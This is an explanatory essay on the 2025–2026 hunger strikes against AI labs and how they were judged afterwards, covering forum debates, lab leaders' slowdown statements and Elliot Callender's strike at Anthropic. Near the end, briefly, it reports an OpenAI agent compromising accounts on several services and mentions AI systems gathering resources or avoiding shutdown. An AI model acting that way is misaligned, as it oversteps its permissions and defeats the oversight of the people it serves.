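Worries about imitation had begun with the first post about Reichstadter's fast. The EA Forum commenter who had ruled out Anthropic giving in admitted having no good way to tell legitimate protest from delusional self-harm, but felt that this was closer to self-harm. The commenter argued that, with so little to gain, the harms should be decisive. Reichstadter was hurting himself, the commenter said, and attention from people he respected would encourage others to hurt themselves for the same reward. The commenter strongly downvoted the post, reported it to the moderators and said that the forum shouldn't make such behaviour visible.

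Someone else objected that the same reasoning would have condemned successful movements in their early days, such as the American civil rights movement, which started small and whose members also risked their health. This person didn't support the fast or think extinction from AI was a serious problem at the moment, but still wanted people who believed in the danger to protest without waiting for the media's permission.

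The reply distinguished hunger strikes from other dangerous protests. When police beat a marcher, the injury reveals something about the police and often causes a backlash against them. A hunger striker outside an office injures himself, and in this case he had many harmless ways to protest. The distinction is reasonable, but it shows only that this fast was a weak protest. It doesn't settle whether a forum should hide news of the fast. Hiding the news would also have hidden the criticism, including the warnings about health.

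The prediction that people would copy the hunger strikes was correct. Remmelt reposted Trazzi's announcement, writing that this might become a trend and adding a line of health advice for anyone considering joining. A reader drily replied that they now had a very salient example of one hunger strike inspiring another. ThePrint describes the fasts as a chain that had by then reached a man in India.

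It is hard to say how much the forums encouraged imitation. Trazzi, the first imitator, posted his reasons for choosing Anthropic on LessWrong a few hours before he began his own fast, so he was reading the discussion there. But the strikers also announced everything on X, and Trazzi wanted the protest to spread. Doctors have seen hunger strikers influence one another in prisons, and Gétaz and colleagues advise against keeping several together because they may harden one another's resolve. In September 2025 the strikers were encouraging one another by video call.

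### Samuel Shadrach's livestreamed fast

The man in India was Samuel Shadrach, a 24-year-old from Bengaluru. ThePrint calls him a graduate of the Indian Institute of Technology in Delhi and of Berkeley, though the Berkeley part seems to have been a machine learning safety programme. He fasted at home and streamed it on YouTube. He demanded a treaty between the United States and China to pause AI research. He feared that a superintelligence could escape human control, and that one that stayed under control would let a handful of AI executives rule the world.

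In an interview on day 8, he said he had come back to LessWrong after two years and found the same people making the same boring speeches, while AI had become far more capable. He had begun to feel that the fate of the species might depend on him taking action himself, and he called that responsibility almost overwhelming. Samin had worried about a similar state of mind.

Shadrach first announced a minimum of seven days and later raised it to 18. He said he would not fast to death, but might consider it if the probability of superintelligence arriving in less than a year were above 50 percent. He told readers that he had prepared for emergencies and that his mental health was manageable, and asked them to trust him on the details. He warned that anyone who used force to stop him, including family, would regret it. By day 13 he was posting on X that nutrient deficiencies were "probably wrecking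 me". ThePrint found that the comments on his videos were more about his health than about AI. One viewer told him the fast wasn't working and he should find another way.

On LessWrong, one user raised the concern that the strike was an empty threat, as others had with Trazzi's. Another replied in Shadrach's defense that deliberate suffering makes people wonder why, which draws attention to the arguments. Shadrach added that he was trying to reach the general public as well as the labs. He said that he had ruled out dying but not harm, and that his life was already clearly worse.

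Reuben Adams criticized Shadrach in the most detail. In his early announcement, Shadrach had listed among his reasons curiosity about how his body would react, and had pointed readers to his channel. Adams thought that this, the lack of a concrete demand and the choice to stream from home meant Shadrach would persuade approximately zero people. Shadrach replied that he did want a treaty, but had asked for attention because he thought he was more likely to get it. He said he would fast outside a lab if someone could solve his visa and funding problems, which he put at $20,000.

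Adams was kinder about the strikes outside Anthropic and DeepMind. He was unsure whether hunger strikes work, and he thought the comments on X and Reddit were mostly dire and might have convinced people that the issue was for "loonies". But the strikes had won some good coverage, and he guessed that they had done more good than harm. He thought they were valuable partly because they showed other worried people that they could protest in public, which might matter later if things got out of hand. Anthropic also couldn't pretend not to have noticed a man outside its door, whereas it could easily ignore a livestream from India or never hear of it.

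Shadrach accepted the point about self-promotion. He responded to the rest by asking for better plans backed by data, and said that LessWrong was full of thinkers who never did anything. When Adams hadn't answered after a day, Shadrach wrote that he was inclined to think Adams opposed all hunger strikes and was inventing excuses. But Adams had already told him that the strikes outside the labs were probably worthwhile.

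## November 2025 to December 2026: how the strikes were judged afterwards

Reichstadter ended his fast after 30 days without meeting Amodei. UnHerd reported that neither Anthropic nor DeepMind responded to the protests. Samin and the other sceptics were therefore right that the fasts would not force a company to give in. Forum users had accused Trazzi of making an empty threat, and the charge also applied to Reichstadter, who had set no limit but stopped about ten days before most deaths from starvation begin.

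In his closing statement, he wrote that people with everything at stake could not stand by while a "malignant conspiracy against the safety and security of the human race" flourished under the protection of corrupt governments. The sentence expresses fear without giving reasons for it, which was Samin's complaint about hunger strikes in general.

The sceptics' predictions about publicity were less accurate. One EA Forum commenter had expected nearly all the attention to come from rationalists and effective altruists, but Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge all covered the fasts, even though only three men took part and one of them fasted for about a week.

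### Trazzi's answer to Samin

Trazzi had told Samin he was fairly confident that the DeepMind strike would turn out to have done more good than harm. He followed up, as promised, on 8 January 2026 with a 22-minute documentary. In the post announcing it, *The hunger strike to stop the AI race*, he called the film the best explanation he could give Samin of why he had fasted and what the main impact had been.

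The post mentions two effects, media coverage and support from DeepMind employees. Trazzi added The Telegraph and Sky News to the list of outlets. Samin had said he would change his mind somewhat if a story went viral in the United States with a good message. The list doesn't show whether that happened, because it doesn't show how many people read the stories or what they took from them, and two of the three outlets Trazzi named are British.

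The employees' support is harder to assess. Trazzi's original theory was that safety-minded staff can pressure a company's leaders, so it matters whether any employees asked for a pause or only wished him well, but the post doesn't include that information. Trazzi's film about his own strike is also not independent evidence. The post reached a modest score of 12 on the EA Forum, and it is unclear whether it persuaded Samin.

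### Hassabis at Davos

Later that month, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis a question very close to Trazzi's. She asked whether he would advocate for a pause in developing bigger models, so that regulation and society could catch up, if all the other big AI companies were willing to pause. "I think so," he replied, according to Nonzero's *Which AI Titan should you root for?*. He said he had always dreamed that the companies would collaborate as AGI came close, in something like an AI version of CERN, the international physics laboratory. But he said a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the rest of the world agreed to at least some minimum standards.

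Trazzi had asked Hassabis to commit DeepMind to stopping, but Hassabis said only that he thought he would argue for a pause. Hassabis's condition was also harder to meet, since it required countries as well as companies to agree. Still, he had now said publicly that he favoured a general pause, which is most of what Trazzi could realistically have won with a conditional demand.

The hunger strike probably had little to do with Hassabis's answer. He presented it as a view he had held for years and had already put on record, so he might well have said the same in August 2025 if asked. That supports Trazzi's judgement that DeepMind could accept the demand, but it also makes it less likely that the fast changed Hassabis's mind. The strike may have made journalists more likely to ask the question, but there is no evidence that Chang got the idea from it.

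AI safety advocates gave Hassabis what the newsletter Nonzero calls an online ovation for promising to pause if everyone else did. Nonzero objected that such a promise is easy to make when nobody expects the others to pause. Samin had made the same objection four months earlier.

In another session at Davos, Amodei said roughly what Hassabis had said, that slowing down would be better for the world but geopolitics made it unrealistic. Both men had in effect said that their objection was to pausing alone. One LessWrong commenter had wanted campaigners to obtain that admission and take it to governments.

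In March 2026 Trazzi helped organise a march on Anthropic called "Stop the AI Race". It shared an organiser and a slogan with the London fast, but the connection is weak, since Trazzi might have organised a march without having fasted. The march was also a different kind of protest, because it required much less of each participant and relied on many more people than the three who had fasted.

### The slowdown calls of September 2026

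Within a year, AI safety became a major public issue, contrary to the prediction of the EA Forum commenter who had also ruled out any concession from Anthropic. On 9 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced in a viral post on X that he had resigned because he feared AI could cause human extinction. Three days later Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs, after years of feuding, endorsed a slower pace within nine hours.

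Hassabis was among them, writing on X that the details of Amodei's idea needed refining but that the "direction is correct", as Hindustan Times' *After Musk and Altman, Google DeepMind founder backs Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) reports. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with him, said the proposal was worth considering. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report based on the Financial Times, Amodei wanted to slow the release of frontier models without completely halting research. Reichstadter had asked for the work to stop and Trazzi for a promise to stop it, so the weekend's statements fell short of both demands.

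The suggestion in the 2025 threads that the strikers needed only one chief executive to speak out looks better in hindsight. Amodei did so in September 2026, and three other chief executives followed the same day. But his statement came just after a resignation, not a hunger strike. *Anthropic Researcher's Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) attributes the surge of attention to statements by researchers and chief executives.

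This fits Samin's view of what the public needed to hear. Coxon gave something up, as the strikers did, but by leaving two leading labs and saying they were "gambling with our lives", he also showed the public that someone who had seen the work from inside was afraid of it, which a protester outside could not do. The fasts may have helped a little by starting conversations among staff that made later dissent easier, but nobody has produced evidence of this.

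### Whether radicals help moderates

A protest that fails to win its own demand can still help other people win theirs. Researchers use the term "radical flank effect" for the way a movement's most confrontational members change how the public and politicians treat its moderates, for better or worse. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers, a research consultant at Social Change Lab, says radicals can help everyone working on a subject by getting more people to talk about it, but can also tarnish the whole movement, particularly if some of them turn violent.

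Her example of the good outcome is Insulate Britain, a climate group that blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the roadblocks, and the group said its direct action had not achieved its goals. But according to Social Change Lab's research, it made insulation a much more prominent issue. More moderate groups working on insulation then made progress, and policy changed.

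If the AI fasts worked like that, they could have succeeded even though Amodei never came down to the street, by getting PauseAI and the policy organisations a better hearing afterwards. No one seems to have measured whether this happened.

The example may not apply to AI. Few voters need persuading that insulation keeps a house warm, so once the roadblocks had put it in the news, moderates had a policy ready to offer a minister. People worried about AI have a harder case to make and agree less about the remedy. Rogers herself thinks the climate movement's variety works because its members share the goal of slowing and reversing the heating, and she wonders whether the groups unhappy about AI could ever find an equivalent. Striking screenwriters, neighbours of a data centre and people who fear extinction may not want the same thing.

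Insulate Britain also stopped traffic. A hunger striker inconveniences nobody, so he probably makes fewer enemies, but he is also much easier to overlook. Trazzi seems to have felt this difficulty. He told Transformer that a small, brief PauseAI protest had frustrated him, and that pressuring a company means coming every day and being "actually annoying". He also named Gandhi as his inspiration, which doesn't fit very well with trying to be annoying, since Gandhi saw his fasts as persuasion.

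Anton Leicht, a researcher and writer, argued in September 2025 that AI safety should not try to become a popular movement. He expected such a movement to produce crude messages and unworkable proposals that would muddy the policy debate. He also thought it "exposes reasonable AI safety organisations to association with perceived crackpot protesters". The harm he describes could occur even if the protesters were not cranks, because policy organisations depend on officials taking their advice seriously, and an official who has just walked past a hunger striker may be slower to do so.

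Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, had a related worry about alliances with the wider anti-AI movement. He expected passionate people who understood the problem poorly to overwhelm the AI safety side, and gave the argument over data centres' water use as an example. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, the activist who joined Reichstadter's vigil, is roughly the sort of ally he meant. Rogers replied that many technical and policy people underestimate the public's ability to follow complicated subjects, and that some are rude about it. She had more sympathy with the fear, shared by PauseAI's American branch, that a mass movement would split along party lines.

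The events of 2026 don't settle the matter. The heads of the biggest labs endorsed a slowdown a year after the fasts, so the strikers evidently hadn't made the idea too embarrassing to mention. However, insiders moved the debate, and Leicht's argument favours working through them. Insiders' gains can also be lost, because a policy with few voters behind it is easy to reverse. Transformer points out that President Trump rescinded the AI order that safety advocates had helped to win from President Biden, and that the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its AI Act.

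### Threats and violence

Leicht's worry became more pressing in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after the authorities and its own security staff warned of a threat they attributed to a senior member of Stop AI. The person was not one of the hunger strikers, and Reichstadter had left Stop AI three months earlier. Stop AI and PauseAI both issued statements condemning all violence. The attack on Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, followed in April 2026.

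A hunger strike is very different from such acts because it harms only the person who chose it. There is no evidence that the fasts led to either event. But people who rarely read about AI protesters may not distinguish between a man who fasts, a group that blocks doors and a person who makes threats, which is a problem for the movement.

Moderates can respond by publicly distancing themselves from more radical groups, as Holly Elmore did with her remark about kicking out Stop AI's founders. That split was over illegal protest, not violence, but it let PauseAI answer clearly when people asked about its connection to Stop AI. However, each public disavowal reminds people that the groups were connected.

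Reuben Adams had valued the 2025 fasts partly because they showed other frightened people that they could protest openly. If some of them feel desperate, it is better for everyone that they have peaceful examples to copy, though the medical risks make a hunger strike a poor one to recommend.

### Elliot Callender's hunger strike

According to *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (Pho, 2026), police arrested demonstrators at Anthropic's headquarters on 19 November 2026, the day the company went public. Four days later Elliot Callender began posting daily updates from a hunger strike outside the same building. He had demonstrated against Anthropic and OpenAI in the months before.

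Callender wants Anthropic to stop working on recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which an AI system improves its own abilities and each version is better at making the next. One of his signs reads RSI as "Really Stupid Idea". Davis (2026) notes in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI* that Anthropic had reported in a securities filing that month that it had passed a threshold requiring precautions against RSI. In June the company had acknowledged that a model able to build its own successor could make it easier for humans to lose control.

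He published eight conditions and said he would stop if any one of them were met. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) lists them:

- Anthropic puts a warning headed "AI might kill everyone" on all its products.
- Anthropic halts all AI research, development and training, and spends at least 80 percent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty between two countries.
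- Governments ratify a treaty that halts further AI research, development and training.
- California or the federal government uses executive powers to halt recursive self-improvement within the country.
- Callender decides that his time would be better spent on something else, such as ways to improve human cognition.
- Someone produces a credible new framework for understanding how agents make decisions.
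- Civil infrastructure collapses for more than 72 hours.
- His health deteriorates past limits he has set.

Some of the list is eccentric and could reinforce a reader's suspicion that AI protesters are cranks. But the first condition is shrewd. Callender is in effect asking Anthropic to tell its customers what it had already told investors in its share prospectus, that AI could end humanity. He wants the warning to explain why gathering resources or avoiding shutdown might be useful to AI systems with very different goals, and how long researchers have discussed the risk of extinction. He also wants it to mention an incident in which an OpenAI agent compromised accounts on several services, including the AI platform Hugging Face.

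That makes the request awkward to refuse, as Trazzi's conditional pause was, with the advantage that no other company has to agree first. It also addresses the complaint that a fast conveys fear without reasons, because the demand includes the reasons. Agreeing would still put Anthropic at a considerable disadvantage, since its rivals' products would carry no such notice. This may be why Callender plans to take the same demand to OpenAI if Anthropic agrees.

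The old objection about empty threats applies more plainly to Callender than to anyone in 2025, because he has announced that he will stop if his health gets too bad, and Anthropic can wait for that. He appears to be relying on publicity instead. He said it would be "bad press" for the company if he had to go 40 days or more to pressure it. Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, treats this remark as a threat. The risk of death also rises steeply at about 40 days, so he may have to choose between striking that long and stopping to protect his health.

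Callender has had more company than Reichstadter had at the start. Sky Parker joined on the second day for a planned four-day fast, and on Thanksgiving several supporters sat with him around a table of empty plates. In InternetUA's third-hand report, *Активіст третій день голодує біля Anthropic, вимагаючи попередити про ризики ШІ* (2026), Callender described the Anthropic employees he spoke to as sympathetic. He said the same of some people he took to be from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that has helped to fund a campaign for pro-AI politicians. Trazzi had described similar encounters outside DeepMind. Protesters now seem to meet friendly staff regularly, but on the evidence so far this has not led a company to respond to a protest. Anthropic did not immediately respond when Davis asked about Callender.

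Pho sees a gap within the AI safety movement between how urgent its advocates say the danger is and how open they are to drastic measures. The same gap appeared in the arguments of September 2025, when Samin shared the strikers' fear but still asked them to eat. He would not have called this a contradiction, because he thought the tactic didn't work. The setting has changed since then. When Reichstadter asked Anthropic to admit to an emergency, most of the public had never heard of it. Callender is sitting outside a company whose chief executive has called for the whole industry to slow down.

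Callender was on his tenth day on 2 December. If he continues, he will reach the fortieth on New Year's Day.
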